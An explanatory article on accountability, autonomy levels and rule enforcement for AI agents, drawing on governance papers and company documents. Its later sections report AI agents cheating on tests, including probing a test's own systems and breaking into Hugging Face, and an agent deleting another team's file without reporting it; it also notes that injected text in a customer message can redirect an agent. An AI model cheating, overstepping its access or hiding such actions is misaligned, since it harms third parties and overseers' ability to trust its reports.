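# Accountability and rules for AI agents, from self-directed to externally governed

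## Agents, their rules and the people who answer for them

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment over several steps to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to act on its answers, an agent sends the email, changes the database record or pays the invoice itself. Agents differ in how far they act without a person watching and in how far other people's rules bind them. Both differences affect who is accountable when an agent does harm.

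Researchers and companies have not settled on one definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and compare two current company definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's definition focuses on whether the system works without the user, while Anthropic's focuses on which part of the system chooses the next step. A program that sends the same reminder every Monday could arguably meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's.

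### How an agent works

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learned from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. The model cannot issue a refund by itself. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the agent as a "wrapper" around the model, ordinary software that feeds the model information and carries out its requests. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's official guidance for organisations that use agents, lists the agent's parts as the model, instructions in ordinary language, a memory, and tools, which let the agent read or change something outside itself. A tool call is a single request to use a tool.

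Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop has written the agent's instructions, including a rule that customers may return goods within 30 days, and has given it three tools, for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked.

1. The software joins the instructions, the customer's message and a description of the tools, and sends all of it to the model.
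2. The model returns a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, in this case the order number to look up.
3. The software reads that text and queries the order database. The result comes back: one kettle, $38, delivered nine days ago.
4. The software adds the result to the text so far and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The model names the next tool, a refund of $38 to the customer's card, and the software passes the request to the payment system.
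6. The loop goes on until the model returns a message without a tool call.

When an agent makes a payment, the model produces a request and other software carries it out. A person or a program can always refuse the request before the software acts on it, and most of the rules on agents apply at that point.

The loop also makes an agent harder to predict than a fixed program. The model produced each step from the results so far, and nobody at the shop wrote down the order in advance. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this "solution autonomy" and reserve "goal autonomy" for the human who sets the aim. The customer's message enters the same stream of text as the shop's instructions, so a false story in the message, or a sentence that imitates an order from the shop, can change what the model requests next.

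### Who controls what

Four parties matter in most cases, and each holds a different piece of the system.

| Party | In the refund example | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | The model and its training | What businesses will use the model for |
| Deployer | The shop | Instructions, tools, spending limits, the points at which staff must approve | Weaknesses in the model that the developer knows about |
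| User | The customer who asks for a refund | The request and the facts in it | The instructions and limits behind the agent |
| Affected third party | An independent seller on the shop's website, whose balance pays for the refund | Nothing, before the event | Often, that an agent took the decision |

One party can hold more than one role, and the names for the roles vary. Reed and colleagues call the third party the "recipient". In the European Union's AI Act, the developer is a "provider", and the business that Reed and colleagues call the user is a "deployer".

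Real chains have more than four links. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with the companies. Nearly all depend on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. One of the 30, Breeze, lets customers of the business-software company HubSpot build agents by filling in templates. The model comes from OpenAI, the platform from HubSpot, and the purpose and permissions from the customer. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is a simpler case, because one company controls the model and the software around it and can see how people use it. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

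The business that deploys an agent may therefore not know about a risk. Reed and colleagues explain that suppliers may keep what they know confidential, may not know that they have created a risk, or may create one that appears only when their separate products run together. They conclude that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the deployer as the main responsible party, but give the other parties a share of the responsibility based on what each contributed and could have prevented.

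IMDA takes a firmer position on deployers, holding that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. The two positions are closer than they look, because a shop that cannot find out how a model fails can still choose how much to risk on it. It can cap refunds at $50, for example, or decide not to connect the model to its payment system at all.

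### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, developed a definition of accountability that several writers on AI have borrowed. He was writing about the officials and agencies of the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body, a superior or even a journalist.

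Suppose the refund agent pays one customer twice and takes both payments from the seller's balance, and the seller sues. The shop now has to explain to a court what happened and why the agent had the power to do it. The court can press for records, find the explanation inadequate and order the shop to repay the seller. All three parts are present, and would be even if the court let the shop off, since Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally penalise anyone but still obtain redress.

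The definition excludes transparency and advance control, which are often mistaken for accountability. If the shop published its agent's records on a website, that would be transparency, and no particular forum would have to read or judge them. A $50 cap on refunds is a control that works in advance and requires no one to explain anything. Bovens treats accountability as one kind of control among several. Most rules on agents are controls of the other kinds. Accountability applies to the people who wrote those rules or failed to write them.

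Could the agent itself be the actor? Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI, using Magna Carta as the model. The charter of 1215 let twenty-five barons hold the king of England to his promises, by force if he gave no redress. In Kun's version, a forum questions a "responsible party" about the AI, judges the answers and can impose sanctions, which should lead to changes in the AI. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction.

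An agent does not fit well as the actor in Bovens's definition. It can generate an explanation on request, but Reed and colleagues point out that a model's account of its reasoning need not be true. A shop can switch an agent off or replace its model, but the shop pays any fine. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* gives the agent "the ultimate responsibility to shield the end user from harm", which under Bovens's definition can only mean that whoever runs the agent has that duty. *No One to Blame* (2026), which also starts from Bovens, follows earlier work in treating developers and users as the actors and regulators as a forum.

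Holding people accountable for an agent's actions leaves a problem, because accountability works partly through anticipation. Bovens observes that officials who foresee a bad verdict adjust their policies beforehand. With an AI agent, the deployer can foresee the verdict, but the model makes the next tool call. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that liability may punish the deployer afterwards but does not explain what keeps the software from taking a harmful shortcut. The deployer, which faces the liability, therefore has to set limits and arrange for records before the agent acts.

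Large organisations posed a similar puzzle long before AI. Bovens calls it the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. A forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to their part. The last option is the fairest and takes the most work. If the forum pursues the organisation, it doesn't have to trace each person's part, which is much of the appeal of pursuing the deployer directly when an AI agent has done harm.

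### Cause, blame and liability

In everyday speech, "responsible" can mean several things besides accountable. Causal responsibility is the factual question of whose act or omission brought the outcome about. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for the outcome, and usually depends on what a person knew and could control. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing blameworthy.

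New York City offered a chatbot called MyCity to people starting or running a business. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, recounts that in 2024 the chatbot told owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled and dismiss employees for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written code instructing it to give those answers.

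A café owner who believed the chatbot might have kept part of the staff's tips. Both the owner's act and the city's earlier decision to put the chatbot online would then have helped cause the staff's loss. The owner might well have to repay the staff, but most people would blame that owner less than an employer who knew the law and ignored it. The city could owe voters an explanation whether or not any court would make it pay. Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines can leave a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

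MyCity only gave advice, so a person still had to act on it before anyone lost money. The refund agent needs no such person.

### The two ends of the range

At one extreme, the shop could tell its refund agent to keep customers happy, connect it to the payment account and let every incoming email start the loop. The model's outputs then determine what to look up, whom to believe and how much to pay. Nobody monitors the exchanges, and nothing outside the model sets a limit. At the other extreme, a program that the agent cannot alter checks every tool call before it runs and blocks any that breaks a rule. The shop's finance department writes the rules: no refund above the price of the order, none after 30 days and no second refund for the same item.

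Neither agent is entirely self-directed or entirely externally governed. The first pursues a goal set by the shop, with habits from the developer's training, so "self-directed" refers only to how it chooses its steps. The second still has some choice in what it looks up and how it words its emails.

Supervision and rules also vary separately. The tightly checked agent may run all night with no one watching. An agent with no written rules may work under a clerk who watches every move and stops it whenever something looks wrong. IMDA similarly distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide when and how to act. Researchers have built numbered scales for autonomy. Rules can be guidance to the model, software that prevents an action, or penalties after the event.

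### Unattended agents in 2025 and 2026

These were largely questions for theorists until companies began to sell agents in large numbers. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues documented, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. Six of the business platforms could start work in response to a trigger such as a new email and finish it without human involvement.

Surveys differ on how many people let agents run that way. EY (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed more than 18,000 adults in 23 markets, and 16% said they used AI systems that act without human intervention. Respondents probably had different systems in mind. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, polled 1,100 developers and other technology workers. SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports that 59% used agents at work, up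 from 31% a year earlier, but 63% rarely or never let one complete a task without human intervention. Usage records from early 2026 also showed that people were mostly involved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and found signs of a human in the loop in 73% of them. Claude classified the calls and could not see any review that took place outside their text.

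In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Farrar writes that this surprised the people who had made the agents. In August, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, which until then had asked the user to approve each action. New sessions on most individual and team plans now send each tool call to a program that blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Before the change, users approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

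## Levels of autonomy and what they measure

The new default in Claude Code changed how often a user had to act before the agent could continue, without changing the model or its tools. Most scales of autonomy are meant to measure how often users must act in this way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers design it "to operate without user involvement". On this definition, developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and can use the same model and tools to build one that asks before every step or one that never asks.

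People often confuse autonomy with capability and agency. Capability is what an agent can technically do, and developers usually measure it by scores on test tasks. Agency is the range of actions open to the agent. It depends mostly on the agent's tools and is close to what IMDA calls the action-space.

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency. An agent that runs unwatched in the background of an application all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that can browse the web, run code and edit files, but keeps stopping to consult the user, has more agency and less autonomy. "Autonomous" therefore does not necessarily mean powerful or dangerous. However long the calculator agent runs alone, the worst it can produce is a wrong number, and its high autonomy means only that nobody will be there to notice the error.

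### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels, each named after the user's role. They give one agent the same job at all five levels to show that the levels do not depend on capability or agency. The agent can operate an ordinary computer that it shares with the user, browse, run code and write documents. Its job is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

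At level 1 the user is an operator. The user decides to read some reports before looking for data, and the agent helps by suggesting search terms, summarising a report at the click of a button and completing lines of code while the user draws a chart. It carries out only what the user has asked for or accepted.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator and no longer does all the planning. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, with the agent reading and summarising while the user forms the hypotheses and analyses the data. When the agent hits a paywall, it reports the problem and the user tells it to skip the article. The user can still take over any part of the job at any time, for instance if the agent repeats the same searches or invents references.

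At level 3, the user acts as a consultant and may not be able to take over from the agent. The user also cannot edit the plan directly and has to ask the agent to change it. For example, if the user asks to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent drops the analysis from its plan. The agent still asks the user which studies deserve a closer look, and the user can pause it and have it redo earlier work.

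At level 4, the user is an approver, who sees the agent's plan but has no say in it. Before the work starts, the user can list the kinds of action that need permission. The agent then contacts the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. When preparing a report, for example, it picks the datasets itself, asks for a password when it reaches a login page, and checks that a casual report in bullet points will do. If the user rejects that format, the agent offers others, whereas at level 3 it might ask what the user wanted from the report.

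At level 5, the user is an observer and cannot reject anything. The agent researches, analyses and writes the whole report, and works around obstacles. The user can read its activity log and shut it off in an emergency. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions where the agent works in a sealed environment, or where the material is so complex that a user's corrections would introduce mistakes.

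The levels correctly rank user control, since the user gives up some of it at each step, but they are a weaker guide to danger. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that can't do so until the user clicks to approve. They write that if a simple click is all the level 4 agent needs, the two agents carry similar risks.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

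The oil company ExxonMobil needed ratings for AI systems that its lawyers and risk managers could use as well as its engineers. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the company, complain that discussions of autonomy often confuse what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do. Organisations separate the two for people. An employee may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's approval. Zheng and colleagues therefore give each system a capability level, from C1 to C5, and a level of allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5.

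| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when someone calls it, like a model that labels images | "Hands on": a person calls the agent for each small task |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise people | "Instructions on": the agent recommends and people carry out |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person has defined, like a junior operator | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, and a person approves its actions or can reverse or contain them |
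| 4 | Works out the steps from a goal, like a senior operator | "Mind on": people set goals and limits beforehand and do not approve single steps |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation, like a plant manager | "Mind off": people set policies and the agent decides within them |

A review then goes as follows.

1. The reviewers rate the capability of the system from its observable behaviour, such as how it reasons, plans and uses tools.
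2. That rating sets a ceiling. A C4 system can receive A4 at most.
3. The reviewers ask whether the risk at a given level of allowed autonomy is acceptable. They consider how much harm the system could do, whether its actions can be undone, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. ExxonMobil uses the risk questionnaires it already had for other AI projects.
4. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level.
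5. If it is too high even at A1, with a person in full control, the company does not deploy the system and the team has to redesign it.

Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to end up between A1 and A3. They describe two systems that ExxonMobil has deployed, each one level below its ceiling.

One of them repairs gaps in the live sensor data that ExxonMobil collects from its drilling operations. When a user asks the system to find and fix gaps, a supervising agent calls on one agent to locate a gap, another to read the logs and work out the cause, and a third to start a job that fills in the missing data. Because the system turns a goal into a series of steps and coordinates them, it counts as C4. ExxonMobil runs it at A3, with a person approving the consequential steps, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other systems that use the same data, introduce errors that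 nobody notices, or waste a lot of computing power. The company was comfortable letting the agents act because staff can compare the results with a reliable record and undo a bad repair, and because each agent reasons through only three or four steps at a time.

The other system advises engineers who run oil and gas fields and review about 20,000 written reports a year. It searches databases and procedures, reads equipment drawings, and calculates what size of equipment a well needs. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 because it passes each question to one specialist agent and does not make its own plan. It could run at A3, but ExxonMobil holds it at A2, where it only recommends. Its answers often depend on an engineer's unwritten knowledge, and there is no independent record to check them against. Installing a pump of the wrong size in a well also can't be undone without consequences.

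The reasons for holding the second system back also weaken the protection that A2 gives. According to Zheng and colleagues, a mistake at A2 is a bad recommendation that a human reviewer can catch. But the engineer has no independent record either, and has only their own judgement to weigh against a fluent, plausible answer. They also acknowledge that advice can make human decisions worse. A2 prevents the agent from acting wrongly by itself, but an engineer misled by the agent can still order the wrong equipment. Zheng and colleagues report no error or accident rates for either system and leave an evaluation of the framework to later work, so the two cases illustrate how reviewers reached a rating without showing that it prevented harm.

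The ceiling is also too strict for narrow work. The calculator agent would probably count as C1, which caps it at A1, where a person must call it for each task. Yet it runs unwatched all day without much danger. Feng and colleagues expressly allow a weak agent to work alone on simple, narrow jobs. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may get greater freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with their own table. The ceiling makes sense for open-ended work, where a weak agent left alone will go wrong.

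### Older and rival scales

Numbered levels of automation are much older than language models. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at MIT described ways to divide control between people and computers in remotely operated undersea vehicles. The best-known scale today is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car combines several automatic functions and the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, it drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere.

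Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the car scale to agents of all kinds. Their scale also has six levels, from a system that does only what its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. They define autonomy as a capacity to act without outside direction, whereas Feng and colleagues define it by how the makers designed the agent to work. An agent that could manage alone but has to ask permission can therefore be rated differently under the two definitions.

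Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four properties needed to describe an agent. The second is efficacy, meaning how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. The other two are the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue and the range of fields it can work in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate each property from 0 to 5 and apply all four ratings to widely different systems.

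| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating but different efficacy ratings. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would treat a program confined to a Go board like one that can operate a web browser.

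The efficacy rating also has a gap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into simulated, "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people, and physical, where it handles material things. The online shop's refund agent fits none of these because it moves real money without a person in between and touches nothing physical. They place Claude with tools mainly in the mediated group but note that it can act more directly through other software, which is how most current agents work.

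Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, instead uses a single five-level scale that combines the breadth of an agent's tasks, who decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. The scale is meant to help courts decide who was in charge, with liability moving away from the user at levels 4 and 5. A single number is attractive for this purpose because a court has to reach one verdict.

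The properties combined in the scale do not always rise together. The calculator agent has a narrow task and no access to the outside world, which would put it at the bottom, but no user decides when or how it does each sum, which would put it near the top. Interface accepts that nobody yet has a good way to measure such levels.

### One agent, several levels

Staufer and colleagues applied Feng and colleagues' scale to the 30 products in their index, and most of the products covered a range of levels. (Feng worked on both projects.) ChatGPT Agent runs from level 2 to level 4. Its chat box accepts both questions and instructions to buy something, and users may not realise which requests will trigger an action in the real world. HubSpot's Breeze is rated between levels 1 and 3 while a business customer is building an agent, and the finished agent reaches level 5 when a change in the customer's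 data triggers it. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, has the highest rating in the index, at levels 4 to 5, because the user can hardly intervene once a task has begun.

Staufer and colleagues gave these ratings without testing how the agents behaved. They still found a problem that an agent's level doesn't show. Level 5 agents are supposed to have an emergency off-switch, but four of the 30 products run autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

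*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) assigns different levels to different steps of one agent's work. It pairs an adapted version of the five autonomy levels with five levels of agency. At the lowest level of agency, an agent can only work on text it is given. At successively higher levels, it can run safe local tools, read outside sources, and make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. At the highest level, it can make payments and final submissions.

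One of their examples is a public-sector organisation that receives letters, emails and receipts. An agent decides which department should handle each item, writes a summary and emails it there. The designers considered having an expert confirm every decision. As the software that sorts the items became more accurate, they dropped that check, and now an item goes to an expert only when the software's confidence falls below a set threshold. The agent works at level 5 on the clear cases and level 4 on the doubtful ones, so an average level would not describe how it handles either. The arrangement also depends on the software's confidence being low when it is wrong, because a high-confidence mistake goes out with no expert review.

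At level 5, a person can step in under the version that Safin and Balta use, but can only shut the agent down under the original, so it helps to check the definitions when comparing such ratings.

Safin and Balta also insist that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who approved it, so a payment is no easier to recover because a manager signed it. They class the emails in their example as reversible, partly because a staff member who receives a misdirected item can notice and correct the error. Anthropic's study of agents in use gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Both classifications are reasonable, so one tool can need two ratings, depending on who receives the email.

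Other recent work also treats autonomy as something to set action by action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a setting in the software around the model, which an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action and relaxing it when an agent has proved reliable. It advises developers against fixing an agent's level of autonomy in advance.

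The shop could apply this to its refund agent. The agent might look up orders without supervision, pay refunds of up to $50 by itself and ask a clerk about anything larger. If the shop's insurer insisted on a single number, it would be prudent to give the level for the most harmful action the agent may take. The insurer would still want to know what the clerk sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps. A clerk who agrees to "refund the customer for the kettle" has not checked whether the agent will send $38 or $380.

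### Agents that supervise other agents

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. This definition is convenient for engineers, but it allows agents to be classed at level 4, with a diligent approver, even if the system includes no humans. For example, the approver could be a supervising agent that assigns tasks to the agents below it and approves their every consequential action.

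Rating a system's parts separately can therefore give a much more reassuring result than rating the whole system. The same is true of capability. Each specialist agent in ExxonMobil's data-repair system is C3, but together they reach C4, so Zheng and colleagues rate the complete system. Safin and Balta similarly argue that a system becomes more autonomous when one agent hands another a subtask that a person used to do, even if no single agent has changed.

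A rating of how closely people supervise should cover the whole system. The parts still need separate attention because each has its own tools and can do its own kind of damage. Safin and Balta also warn that an error by a subordinate agent is harder to trace than one by a person. The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping oversight consistent along the chain.

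### Measuring autonomy in practice

A developer can claim any level of autonomy for its agent, so Feng and colleagues propose a test they call an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who can also give advice, and so on. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. The test would also support the autonomy certificates they want outside bodies to issue.

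The test does not quite measure autonomy as the paper defines it, as a design decision separate from capability. An agent that fails alone and succeeds with advice has shown a lack of capability. For example, a clumsy agent whose makers gave the user no means to intervene is at level 5 by design, but it would fail the first round of the test, and there would be no way to help it in the second.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025) proposes scoring the code that connects an agent's model to its tools and users, without running the agent. This is cheaper and safer than a live trial. Feng and colleagues accept the method as a preliminary check but object that code does not show how users and agents interact.

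The fullest evidence on that comes from a February 2026 study by Anthropic, which treats autonomy as a product of the model, the user and the software together. Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, measuring each from when the agent started work to when it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat.

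The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It adds that, among its own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. For comparison, it cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's estimate is for a success rate of 50%, and an agent that fails half the time is a poor candidate for less supervision. Turn length is also a rough measure, as Anthropic says. A faster model finishes sooner, and turn length does not show whether the user was watching.

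People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every action and start stepping in when something looks wrong. However, the people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the beginning. Either way, a user who approves nothing in advance but can interrupt and redirect the agent does not clearly fit any of the five roles, because that user has given up the approver's veto but kept more control than an observer.

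Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Whether it stopped at the right moments is unknown.

Anthropic's other source was the sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. Claude classified the calls and detected signs of human involvement less often on harder work, in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures are probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible.

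Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and the averages for groups of similar calls support the distinction between the two. Routine checks on whether a computer system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, much like the calculator agent. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are useful mainly for comparing groups, and some of the riskiest actions may have been simulations. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the results before relying on them, so trust in agents may develop differently in medicine or law.

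None of these figures can establish how carefully people reviewed what they approved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approval is a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration or the company's policy says. To support a claim that people are in control, a company would have to show how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. It could also test reviewers with harmless-looking proposals that contain a serious error, count how many they approve, and block all of them from taking effect.

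## Where a rule can sit: in the agent, around it, or in penalties afterwards

Supervision and external rules vary separately, so they can combine in four ways. Suppose the online shop has a second agent, which orders stock from suppliers. The shop can have a buyer look at each order or let the agent order alone. It can also limit what the agent orders or set no limits. The model and tools are the same in all four arrangements.

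| | External rules | No external rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Watched** | A buyer approves each order, and software rejects any order above $2,000 or from an unlisted supplier | A buyer approves each order and relies on their own judgement |
| **Unwatched** | The agent orders overnight, and the same software rejects the same orders | The agent orders overnight from any supplier at any price |

A buyer can catch an absurd order that no rule covers, but may approve a bad one when tired. Although the software applies its limits at any hour, it will approve an order for forty ugly lamps if they cost $1,900 and come from a listed supplier.

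At the highest level of autonomy that Zheng and colleagues allow in their scheme, people set policies and then let the agent act unwatched. There is no routine way to undo its actions. The organisation that delegated the authority remains accountable, and Zheng and colleagues attribute failures to bad policy or governance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a similar level, at which an agent takes consequential actions by itself within a "bounded authority envelope".

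How tightly an agent is governed depends on where people encode its rules. A rule about payments may have the same wording in the agent's instructions and in the payment software, but only the payment software can stop a payment.

### Three ways to apply one rule

The shop does not allow refunds after 30 days, and it can apply that rule to its refund agent in three ways.

- **Guidance** is a rule given to the agent through training or instructions, and it works only if the agent follows it. The shop writes "no refunds after 30 days" in the agent's instructions.
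- **Prevention** uses surrounding software to make the forbidden action impossible. The payment system compares the dates and refuses to pay.
- **Sanctioning** leaves the action possible but detects and penalises violations. A late refund goes through, an audit finds it that night, and the agent loses its power to pay refunds for a week.

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several software agents share an environment, call prevention "regimentation", and many call sanctioning "enforcement". But in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) use "enforcement" for both prevention and sanctioning, and call sanctioning the "regulated" kind.

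### Guidance, from prompts to constitutions

The simplest way to guide an agent is with a system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the expert systems of the 1980s. An engineer could add a rule to an expert system's store of knowledge, where it stayed, and could trace its effect on any answer. A language model has no such store, and an instruction in a prompt affects only the current session. To change the model itself, a developer has to train it further, which is expensive, and nobody can inspect the model afterwards to check that it contains the rule.

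Developers also publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI (2025) says the overarching goals in its *Model Spec* are "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict, so the document ranks instructions by authority. In two examples from OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the safety rule outranks a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted outranks the general policy against abuse. Users and developers can override a larger set of defaults, but not the fairly small set of "hard rules", which are mostly prohibitions.

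In the *Model Spec*, "hard" describes a rule's rank among instructions. A hard rule is still guidance, because nothing in the document stops the output if the model fails to follow the rule.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that developers can train a model to follow clear rules and decision procedures, or try to cultivate good judgement. Anthropic relies mostly on judgement. It compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to work without a rigid checklist, and it wants Claude to handle situations that rules don't cover. The document therefore explains its reasoning, which Anthropic wants Claude to understand and "ideally agree with". It also keeps a few hard constraints. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, cites a ban on helping with biological weapons as an example, and reports that Anthropic uses the document in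 training to generate data and rank the model's responses.

Knowing the reason for a rule helps an agent most when the rule fits a case badly. Suppose a customer spent three weeks in hospital and asks for a refund on day 31. An agent that knows only the 30-day rule refuses, but one that also knows the rule exists because the shop cannot resell old stock might see that one day makes no difference. The same flexibility also helps a customer who invents the hospital stay. Firm rules are also easier to audit, since anyone can compare two dates, while checking whether the agent judged well requires further judgement.

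That matters to a court or regulator looking for a standard to hold the developer to. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in an article quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, accepts that much of the constitution is broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. He still thinks it makes a real contribution to transparency and accountability, because its definitions, examples and ranked priorities help outsiders interpret what Claude does.

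### How well guidance holds

For guidance to work, an agent has to recognise that a rule applies and give it priority over finishing the task. It also has to keep doing so when later text, such as a customer's email, conflicts with the rule. When guidance fails, the agent often finishes the task and leaves no sign that it broke a rule.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested how well written prohibitions prevent cheating by giving 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating, and the second told the model to solve the exercise legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The third and strictest listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the first set to 8.5% under the strictest. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and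 the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own systems. Four models cheated more under a prohibition, though some of those increases may be chance, since each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions.

The differences between models are larger still. In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often agents built on 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

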